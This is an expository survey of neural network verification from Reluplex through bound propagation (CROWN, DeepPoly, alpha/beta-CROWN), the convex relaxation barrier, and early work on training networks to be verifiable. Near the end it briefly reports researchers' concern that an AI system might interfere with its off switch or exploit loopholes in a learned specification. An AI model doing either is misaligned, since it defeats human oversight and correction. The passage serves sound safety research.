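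Two of their objections apply to any solver, however fast. Nobody can list all the natural images around which a classifier should be robust, and the small regions that researchers check around each image are somewhat arbitrary. They also raised the possibility that "no verification system will ever exist", because no model will ever be fully robust and accurate. This seems to confuse having a verifier with having robust networks to verify. A verifier can work correctly on a network that isn't robust by returning a counterexample, though if no network is ever robust, there will be few good properties to prove.

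### How Reluplex works

The name Reluplex stands for "ReLU with simplex". The simplex method is a standard algorithm that takes a set of linear equations and lower and upper limits on the variables, and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that no such values exist. It starts from a guess, such as all zeros, and repairs one violation at a time. If it needs to change a variable that an equation determines, it first rewrites the equation so that a different variable stands alone on the left, a step called pivoting. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can move to bring it back, the constraints contradict each other.

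A ReLU is not linear, so simplex cannot handle it directly. Splitting every ReLU into its two linear cases solves this, but can produce as many as 2^n problems for n ReLUs. Katz and colleagues instead gave each ReLU two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and at first let simplex treat them as unrelated. The solver can violate the rule f = max(0, b) temporarily and repair it later, along with any other violated constraints.

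Their own example is a network with one input x and two ReLUs, described by

b1 = x, b2 = −x, y = f1 + f2

Can an input between 0 and 1 produce an output between 0.5 and 1? Reluplex sets everything to zero and then makes these repairs:

| Repair | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y differs from f1 + f2 |
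| Raise f1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f1 differs from max(0, b1) |
| Raise b1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b1 differs from x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b2 differs from −x |
| Lower b2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

The input 0.5 works, and Reluplex found it without splitting any ReLU into cases.

Repairs alone are not always enough. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the question is whether y can reach 1.5. It cannot, because y is the distance of x from zero, but the repairs can repeat forever without establishing this. If x is 1, then f1 is 1, and f2 would have to be 0.5 for y to reach 1.5, but its ReLU outputs 0. Setting f2 to 0 lowers y to 1, and raising y to 1.5 again returns f2 to 0.5.

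Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU, and after five it splits that ReLU into its two cases. If b2 is at most 0, then f2 is 0, so y equals f1 and cannot exceed 1. If b2 is at least 0, then x is at most 0, so f1 is 0 and y equals f2, which cannot exceed 1 either. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, which proves that y is always below 1.5. If repairs keep failing, every ReLU eventually gets split, so the search always ends and the method is complete.

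Much of the speed comes from calculating tighter limits on the variables as the solver runs. If the limits show that b is never negative, the ReLU must be on, and if they show that b is never positive, it must be off. In either case, the solver doesn't need to split that ReLU. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits settled all the others. The solver also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. A large network can require millions of pivots, and exact fractions would be at least ten times slower, so the solver uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, which means its answers are not truly sound.

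### Why the problem is NP-complete

In an appendix, Katz and colleagues proved that no such trick can make verification fast for every network, unless a great many other famous problems are easy too. Their starting point was 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each joining three statements with "or", such as "p or q or not r". They turned any such list into a ReLU network:

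1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r.
2. For each clause, add up its three values and compute 1 − ReLU(1 − sum). This is 1 if at least one of the values is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0.
3. Add up the results for all n clauses. The total is n exactly when every clause is true.

The network's output can therefore equal n if and only if all the clauses can be true at the same time, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

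A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 ("half true"). The appendix adds a small circuit to exclude them, but the condition it places on that circuit allows 0.5. The theorem still holds, because other circuits exclude all of these inputs. For example, one can require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0, which for x from 0 to 1 is true only when x is 0 or 1.

The other half of the proof is that a counterexample can be checked easily, by running the network once. Nobody knows a similarly short way to confirm, for every network, that no counterexample exists. This fits experience in practice, where finding a violation is usually quicker than proving there is none.

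The theorem is good evidence against any forecast of a verifier that is fast on all networks. It cannot be used to predict how long verifying a particular trained network will take, because the proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles, and training may produce nothing like them. Chip designers routinely use SAT solvers even though SAT is just as hard in the worst case, but it does not follow that trained networks must be easy to verify.

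### The collision-avoidance networks

The main test of Reluplex was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system under development for unmanned aircraft. It looks up its advice in a large table that models about 120 million situations, as Kuper explains in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to*. Even a reduced version of the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a problem for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. As with the flight-control networks of 2002, the table recorded the intended behavior.

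There were 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each had 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs were the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. The outputs were scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chose the advisory with the lowest score.

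Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and checked each one on the networks it applied to. The times below are averages per network, which I have rounded.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours per proof |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 8 minutes for the proof, 39 per violation |
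| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 11 minutes |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 5 minutes |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | |
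| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled all but five of the 171 questions in about ten days of computing, proving 130 and finding violations in 36. The first property required about 37,000 splits per network on average, a tiny fraction of 2^300, but these still took hours. The size of the input region again seems to matter a great deal. The "straight ahead and approaching" property covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a narrow range of angles, while the property about strong turns, which timed out, covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every angle and the full range of speeds.

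The team decided that 35 of the 36 violations were acceptable. The networks lean heavily toward repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can reasonably score worst if the previous advice was to turn, and the property should not have ruled this out. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also revealed, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. None of the proofs established that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggested proving that by combining their work with a separate analysis of the aircraft's motion.

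They also tested local robustness around five inputs on one of the networks. For one input, they took 609 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.025, and 24 seconds to find a counterexample for changes of up to 0.05. The limit of the network's robustness at that input is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05.

The Reluplex paper compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours per problem. Of the four SMT solvers tested for comparison, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five, which required splitting into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, in between 2 and 93 seconds each. Reluplex clearly did best, but a suitable input existed in all eight problems, so the comparison measured only how fast the solvers could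 find such an input, not how fast they could prove that none existed.

Katz and colleagues stated that their networks were an order of magnitude larger than any that existing methods had verified. The claim is fair, since the earlier tools they cite handled at most 20 hidden units. But attacks still worked on far larger networks than proofs did. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for a network with about a billion parameters, while each collision-avoidance network had about 13,000.

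### Other ways to a proof

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Oxford method that Goodfellow and Papernot mentioned. The method replaces the infinite set of images around a given image with a finite set of points, searches all of them, and analyzes the network layer by layer using Z3. The tool, DLV, ran on ImageNet classifiers, which were far beyond what any complete solver of the time could handle.

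How much this proves depends on how the network behaves between the points. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DLV as guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists. Katz and colleagues objected that the guarantee holds only if the finite set of points correctly represents the infinite set of inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that DLV also assumes only some of the hidden units matter for each input. DLV could miss an adversarial example that breaks these assumptions. Later work closed part of the gap with Lipschitz constants. Without them, the ImageNet results should not count as proofs about every input in the region.

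Ruediger Ehlers built a solver called Planet, which he presented in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). A SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices, guesses whether each ReLU is on or off, and a linear approximation of the whole network helps it reject bad guesses early. If a ReLU's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the approximation uses the limits

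ReLU(x) ≥ 0, ReLU(x) ≥ x, ReLU(x) ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)

The small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) shows why this helps. With both inputs between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic proved only y ≤ 4. Here l is −2 and u is 2, so the last limit gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel because the linear limits express both ReLUs in terms of their shared inputs. This proves y ≤ 3 without any splitting. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) confirms that Planet's approximation is tighter than Reluplex's, but notes that Planet had no method for choosing which ReLUs to split first. Ehlers acknowledged this, and described his solver as "still quite fragile and prone to timeouts" on difficult properties, such as one for a handwritten-digit classifier. He defended the restriction to piecewise linear functions on the grounds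 that they were "often the only ones used in modern network architectures anyway". That was reasonable in 2017, but the spread of transformers has made the restriction much more serious.

Tjeng and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU y = max(0, x) gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

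These constraints force y to equal x if a is 1, and to equal 0 if a is 0. The solver first solves an easier problem in which a can be a fraction, and branches into the two cases only where it has to.

The limits l and u matter a great deal. Suppose x is 0, so that y should also be 0. With limits of −1 and 1, a half-open switch (a = 0.5) lets y rise to 0.5. With limits of −1,000 and 1,000, it lets y rise to 500, and the easier problem then gives almost no information. When Katz and colleagues tested Gurobi, they used an encoding of this type with one very large constant in place of both limits. That may explain part of Gurobi's poor results, so their comparison does not settle whether mixed-integer programming is worse than Reluplex. Tjeng and colleagues had used mixed-integer programming on a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs by 2019, when a later version of their paper was out.

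### What the Reluplex team expected next

Katz and colleagues concluded that their technique "holds much potential for verifying real-world DNNs" (deep neural networks). They did not predict how large a network it would be able to verify, or when. They planned to make it scale better through engineering, smarter repair strategies and fewer splits. They also wanted stronger guarantees of soundness, either from repeating the final calculation in exact arithmetic or from proofs that a separate program could check. They speculated that the same repair mechanism would work for other piecewise linear layers, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values.

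Their expectation about scale came true for the field before it did for their method. Mixed-integer programming took verification from 300 ReLUs to 48,064 in about two years, though on a different kind of network and property. Another solver, Planet, could already handle more kinds of layers in 2017, with support for max-pooling and convolutional layers, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021). The collision-avoidance networks outlasted the original solver and are still used as a test in the annual competition.

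Some people outside the field did not notice the progress. In a 2018 keynote quoted in New Electronics' *Momentary lapses of reason*, Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at the German Research Centre for AI, said, "At the moment, we don't have any verification technology for deep-learning networks." Taken literally, this was false, because researchers had used Reluplex to prove properties of deep networks a year earlier. But it was close to true for the networks that recognize pedestrians in self-driving cars, which were the article's main subject.

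Researchers are still building on the original method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts it to convolutional networks and, like the 2017 paper, cites the success on the collision-avoidance networks as a reason for optimism.

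## Faster proofs through bound propagation, 2018 to 2021

In 2017, a complete solver could need hours to prove one property of a network with 300 ReLUs. From 2018, several research groups gave up completeness and got results for networks more than thirty times that size in about a minute. Their verifiers compute guaranteed bounds on each layer's values, and use them to bound the output. If the output bounds are tight enough, the verifier has proved the property; otherwise it returns "unknown". By 2021, researchers had combined these fast bounds with case splitting, which made the verifiers complete again and still much faster than the older solvers.

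### Replacing a ReLU with two straight lines

Suppose bounds on the earlier layers show that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. As in Ehlers's solver Planet, the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph gives an upper limit, because the graph bends only upward:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

From below, any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do:

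ReLU(z) ≥ α·z

α·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Replacing a curve or a bend with straight lines in this way is called linear relaxation.

Planet passed its lines to a linear programming solver, but bound propagation does not need one. To find an upper bound on the output, bound propagation replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line. This leaves a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, and the step is repeated until only the network's inputs remain. A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, so the last step is simple arithmetic.

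For the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line for each ReLU is z/2 + 1, where z is that ReLU's input. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound that Planet's limits give. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound of 4, and the true maximum is 2.

### CROWN and DeepPoly

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The earlier method Fast-Lin gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN instead chooses the lower line's slope separately for each ReLU to minimize the area between the line and the ReLU. The slope is 1 if u is at least |l|, and 0 otherwise. This change enlarged the region that the team could prove safe by up to 26%.

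CROWN also handles smooth activation functions, which Planet and Reluplex could not. Where the curve bends downward, CROWN uses a tangent as the upper bound and a line joining two points on the curve as the lower bound between those points. Where the curve bends upward, it swaps the two. Bounding networks with smooth activations took only about 20% longer than bounding ReLU networks.

For a network with m layers of n units each, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³. Doubling the width multiplies the running time by about eight, which is a large increase but still much slower growth than the exponential growth of a complete search. Zhang and colleagues reported computing bounds for a network with over 10,000 units in about a minute on a single processor core.

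*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly, which uses almost the same lines but comes from the study of ordinary programs. DeepPoly stores one linear upper limit, one linear lower limit and a plain interval for every value in the network. Singh and colleagues allow only one lower limit, although a ReLU has two natural ones (0 and z), because if p ReLUs with positive weights each kept both, the next layer could have 2^p lower limits.

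The worked example in the DeepPoly paper contains the small network above, and DeepPoly also gets 3 where intervals give 4. The example then adds a second layer and two output scores, and the goal is to prove that the first score is always higher. The first score lies between 1 and 5.5 and the second between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove this. But when DeepPoly traces the difference between the scores back to the inputs, it finds that the first is always higher by at least 1. Most of the benefit of linear bounds comes from keeping track of shared inputs like this.

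DeepPoly's bounds also allow for the rounding in computer arithmetic, which Reluplex's did not. The team used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotations of an image, which they described as the first proof of its kind. They cut the range of angles into small pieces, put a box around all the images that each piece can produce, and verified each box separately.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that better relaxations would not close the gap between what verifiers could prove and what was true. Many new relaxations were appearing at the time, so it was natural to expect that better ones eventually would.

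The paper's argument starts from the fact that nearly all the fast methods relax one ReLU at a time. For a single ReLU, the tightest convex relaxation is the triangle enclosed by the upper line and the two lower limits 0 and z. (A shape is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.) A method that relaxes each ReLU separately can do no better than this triangle, whatever else it does. The paper proves that methods based on the dual problem, a standard reformulation in optimization, have the same limit.

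For the small network, that limit is 3. When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, both ReLUs receive 1 and output 1, so y is 2. But each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, and the relaxation lets both outputs be that high at once.

To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds that any such method could achieve. They had to solve linear programs for every unit in a network, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those of a quick bound-propagation method, an attack, and the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour time limit. The table gives some of their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each figure is a bound on the share of test digits that the network gets wrong when an adversary may change the image.

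| Training | Largest change | At least (attack) | Mixed-integer solver | At most (best relaxation) | At most (quick method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the true error rate was at most 34.37%, but the best possible relaxation could only guarantee a rate of at most 61.59%. So on at least 27 of every 100 digits, the network was robust but no method of this kind could prove it. The gap is much smaller in the last row, where training had made the network easy to verify.

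The team also measured how large a change they could prove harmless, using ten images from each of two datasets. For digit classifiers not trained for provable robustness, the smallest harmful change the attack found was 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest change proved harmless. Some of that gap could exist because the attack missed smaller harmful changes. But the attack came very close to the solver's lower limit in the error table, so the relaxation probably causes most of the gap.

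Salman and colleagues called their result "a definitive ceiling on most current methods". The mathematical result still holds for methods that relax each ReLU separately, but as a forecast about verification it was much narrower than the word "barrier" suggests. They knew this, and in an appendix they listed ways to get past the barrier, including splitting undecided ReLUs into cases, relaxing several ReLUs together, and relaxing a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Within two years, researchers had made progress with all of these.

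### Getting past it by splitting

Branch and bound can use relaxed bounds for its cases, splitting one undecided ReLU at a time into "on" and "off" wherever the bound is too loose. For the small network, the upper bounds are:

| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Upper bound on y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| relaxed | relaxed | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| off | relaxed | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| on | relaxed | (3·x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | 3 |
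| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Splitting only the first ReLU does not improve the overall bound, because the "on" case still allows 3. Splitting the second ReLU as well lowers the bound to 2, the exact answer. The second split is needed only where the first ReLU is on, so three cases are enough, compared with four for a search without relaxation. On a large network this can save much more work, since one good bound may settle a case that contains thousands of undecided combinations.

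Until 2020, most verifiers of this type solved a linear program for every case. Linear programs give fairly tight bounds, but their solvers are slow and hard to run in parallel. Bound propagation, like running the network, consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) can do in parallel. But researchers considered its bounds too loose to be useful in a complete search.

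### α-CROWN: adjusting the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tightened the bounds in *Fast and Complete* by making the slopes of the lower lines adjustable. Their technique, later known as α-CROWN, starts from CROWN's slopes and improves them by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any point without losing soundness.

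The small network shows what this gains. Suppose the property to prove is y ≥ x1, which is true. CROWN's rule gives both lower lines a slope of 1, so y ≥ 2·x1. This only shows that y − x1 is at least x1, which can be as low as −1. DeepPoly's rule breaks the tie the other way and picks 0, which also leaves −1. But with a slope of 1/2 for both,

y ≥ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 = x1

and the proof is complete without any splitting.

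Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN's bounds could be tighter than those of a linear program. The usual linear program takes the limits l and u for each ReLU as fixed, after a fast method has calculated them, whereas α-CROWN also tightens those limits by adjusting the slopes in earlier layers. This does not breach the barrier, because Salman and colleagues had already given their linear programs the best possible limits, and without splitting, α-CROWN cannot produce tighter bounds than those programs.

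The verifier processed cases in batches of 200 to 400. On the hardest problems for one of the test networks, it examined about 97,000 cases in an average of 634 seconds, while the best rival based on linear programming examined 968 in 1,255 seconds. Because the verifier could compute about 200 times as many bounds per second, each bound mattered less.

The size of the speedup depends on which verifier α-CROWN is compared with. On the deepest of the three test networks, it was 35 times as fast as a basic verifier that used linear programs and 23 times as fast as the best such verifier. But it was less than 3 times as fast as another new verifier that also ran on a GPU, and that verifier was very slightly faster on the hardest problems mentioned above. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from moving the work to GPUs, which more than one group was doing at the time.

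### β-CROWN: remembering the splits

Xu and colleagues themselves pointed out a flaw in splitting with plain bound propagation. Suppose a verifier tries to prove y ≥ x1 by splitting both ReLUs instead of adjusting slopes. In the case where both are on, y is 2·x1, so y − x1 equals x1. This case contains only inputs for which x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0, so x1 is never negative. But plain bound propagation ignores these conditions and minimizes x1 over the whole square, which gives −1. The proof fails, and there are no ReLUs left to split.

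Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound is incomplete with bounds from bound propagation alone, although some earlier work had assumed that any sound bounding method would make it complete. They restored completeness by calling a linear programming solver when the search could make no further progress.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for that solver. Their method subtracts a multiple of each quantity that the split has made non-negative. In the case where both ReLUs are on, this gives

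x1 ≥ x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

for any β1 and β2 that are not negative. If both are 1/2, the right-hand side is exactly 0, and the case is proved. The verifier finds good multipliers by the same kind of gradient search that it uses for the slopes, again on a GPU, and stopping early never makes the bound wrong. With the best slopes and multipliers, the result matches a linear program that includes the split conditions.

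Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on the same three networks as Xu and colleagues. The networks classify small color photographs and have a few thousand ReLUs each. Each problem was to prove that no small change to a photograph makes the network give one particular wrong label. The table shows the average time over 100 problems per network and the share of problems that ran past the one-hour limit.

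| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (linear programs) | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| α-CROWN | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB (another GPU method) | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, none |
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, none |

The paper describes a speedup of "up to three orders of magnitude" over methods using linear programs. The averages here show a factor of 20 to 480, but they understate the difference because BaBSR often hit the time limit. β-CROWN was about twice as fast as BaDNB, which appeared at about the same time. Part of its lead over α-CROWN came from a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split. With the older rule, β-CROWN took 226, 118 and 6 seconds.

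α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines both techniques, won the field's 2021 competition and is still in use. In a tutorial on proving things about control systems, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that a GPU can now process tens of thousands of cases at once. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh were among the authors of CROWN, the barrier paper, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, so two of the people who described the barrier also helped to get past it.

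### Tighter relaxations and what they cost

Splitting avoids the barrier by making more cases. The alternative is a tighter relaxation within each case. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) showed that this is possible even with one ReLU at a time, by relaxing the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. In the small network, the first ReLU computes ReLU(x1 + x2). Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1,

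ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

and in the same way

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2

Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without splitting. The triangle cannot express these limits because it depends only on the sum x1 + x2, not on the separate ranges of x1 and x2.

The number of limits of this kind grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a ReLU, so a practical method has to start with a few and add others only when they exclude a solution that the current relaxation wrongly allows. Using these added constraints, which optimization researchers call cutting planes, the paper's fast algorithm beat the strongest algorithm subject to the barrier. Salman and colleagues' result therefore does not apply to every method that handles ReLUs one at a time.

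A multi-neuron relaxation instead puts a joint limit on several ReLUs. In the small network, the absolute values of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 sum to at most 2, so the outputs of the two ReLUs also sum to at most 2. That constraint alone also gives the exact answer. A real network has far too many groups of ReLUs to try them all, so the difficulty is choosing which ones to consider.

Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on 1,000 images per network. They ran β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier, stopping its search early. The table shows the share of images proved robust and the average time per image for three digit classifiers.

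| Method | 5 layers of 100 units | 8 layers of 200 units | Larger convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 16.0%, 0.7 s | 25.9%, 5.6 s | 71.1%, 21 s |
| kPoly (multi-neuron) | 44.1%, 307 s | 50.6%, 464 s | 73.6%, 40 s |
| OptC2V (cutting planes) | 42.9%, 137 s | 52.8%, 3,451 s | 77.1%, 102 s |
| PRIMA (multi-neuron) | 51.0%, 159 s | 62.4%, 395 s | 77.5%, 11 s |
| β-CROWN, stopped early | 69.9%, 102 s | 73.5%, 95 s | 79.3%, 3.1 s |
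| Most that attacks leave possible | 84.2% | 91.1% | 80.4% |

On the two small networks, the tighter relaxations proved about two to three times as much as CROWN but took roughly 70 to 600 times as long. Splitting, the method β-CROWN uses, proved even more and took less time than the tighter relaxations. The times are only roughly comparable because CROWN ran on a CPU and β-CROWN on a GPU. On the small networks, β-CROWN also used a mixed-integer solver, which took up most of the allowed time tightening the bounds on individual ReLUs.

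Semidefinite programming, a more powerful kind of optimization that can represent how ReLUs in the same layer interact, took the most computation of the ways around the barrier. Wang and colleagues estimated that verifying 200 images with it would take 5,400 hours on a GPU. On one digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, it proved robustness for 43.4% of the images and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved robustness for 70.5% and averaged 21 seconds per image.

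Researchers have since tried to get the benefit of multi-neuron relaxations without computing all of them. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) uses a scoring rule to pick two or three ReLUs and writes joint constraints only for those. Small groups limit the computation, since a group of two needs 4 constraints, a group of three needs 20 and a group of four needs 72. The rule comes from branch and bound, which uses similar scores to choose the most promising ReLU to split.

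They built this into Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and ran it on 344 robustness problems with a limit of nearly four hours each. This partial version solved 301, compared with 202 for Marabou with DeepPoly's bounds. A full version, which wrote joint constraints for almost every ReLU, solved only 94 because calculating them took so long. The full version did better on one network, which combined ReLUs with multiplication and softmax (a smooth function that turns scores into probabilities). It solved all 36 problems there, while the partial version solved 29. Plain DeepPoly was fastest on many of the easier problems, which didn't need the extra constraints. The study did not compare the method with α,β-CROWN, so it is hard to say how much the method would add to the fastest verifiers.

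### What "scale" meant in these papers

Zhang and colleagues wrote that CROWN "can scale to large NNs", which was true when measured by number of units. But the proofs for their largest network, which classified small color photographs, covered changes of only 0.00114 per pixel on average. If pixel values span a range of 1, as is usual, that is less than a third of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the region covered contains no other image that such a file can store. The proofs also ruled out only one randomly chosen wrong label per image, which is less than local robustness requires.

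*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) reported a more impressive result for DeepZ, DeepPoly's predecessor. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved robustness to changes of up to 0.1 for 97% of test images, in an average of 133 seconds. The network had almost certainly been trained for robustness in some way. An image cannot be proved robust if an attack on it succeeds, and on the ordinary digit classifier that Salman and colleagues tested, attacks with changes half that size succeeded on 53% of the images.

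An incomplete verifier can also finish quickly on a network without proving much about it. On the digit classifier in the semidefinite programming comparison, CROWN took a tenth of a second per image but proved robustness for only 1.0% of the images. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be robust. A claim that a method "scales" to networks of a certain size is therefore of little use without the share of properties proved.

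Xu and colleagues called their verifier "more scalable on larger (wider or deeper) NNs". They based this on its good results on networks with several thousand ReLUs, which are smaller than the largest networks CROWN handled. But their problem was harder, because a complete verifier has to prove or disprove each property. They used "scalable" to describe how many hard properties a verifier could settle, rather than how many units it could process, as the word had meant for CROWN.

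Recent claims about scalability need the same care. Li and colleagues claim "superior scalability" for control problems, but the first two worked examples in their tutorial have one and two inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input region into small boxes, which is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels. Shmuel and Katz expect the advantage of their partial method over the full one to grow on larger networks. That is plausible, because the full method needs more constraints as the network grows, but the networks in their main comparison had 500 and 800 hidden units.

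Even β-CROWN left many images undecided on some networks. On one classifier of small color photographs, trained on adversarial examples, it proved robustness for 46.5% of the images. Attacks showed that at most 65.0% could be robust, so 18.5% remained undecided. On a residual network (one with connections that skip layers) for color photographs, it left no images undecided. It proved robustness for 24.8%, and the network either mislabeled each of the others or changed its answer under attack. A perfect verifier could not have proved more, so the only way to raise the figure was to change the network.

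## Training networks so that they can be verified, 2018 to 2026

As early as 2018, several researchers hoped that verification would become much easier if developers trained networks to be easy to prove things about.

### What researchers expected in 2018 and 2019

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, considered how developers could ensure that a powerful AI system never fails catastrophically, even on unusual inputs. He saw two obstacles to proving this, the complexity of the systems and the lack of a specification. He thought complexity might be manageable if developers could train a system to be easy to verify and needed to prove only an easy property, one the system satisfies by a wide margin. The lack of a specification seemed worse to him. He suggested some ways around it, such as using a slow, trusted model of a human overseer as the specification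 for a fast system, but expected each to need help from other methods.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, were more optimistic about the size of network that could be verified. They noted that verified models had grown to over a million parameters, and took this as a sign that "verifying practically sized RL models might soon be within reach". In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They hoped to prove, for example, that such a system does not interfere with its off switch or cause harmful side effects.

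Those requirements are hard to write as formulas, so they proposed that a second learned model could supply the specification, and pointed out that a proof would then be only as useful as that model was accurate. They also warned that a system trained to be easy to verify may learn to exploit loopholes in the specification and behave badly even though the proof is correct.

DeepMind researchers were already training networks this way. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues reported that a very simple bounding method gave strong results, "contrary to prior belief". They expected the next advances to come from tighter bounds and from training networks to satisfy richer specifications, such as consistency with the laws of physics. But they acknowledged that formal verification did "not easily scale to modern deep learning systems",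 which could have hundreds of millions of parameters.

### Training on a guaranteed bound

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. For an image whose correct label has score s, a common choice is

loss = log(1 + the sum of e^(t − s) over the scores t of all wrong labels)

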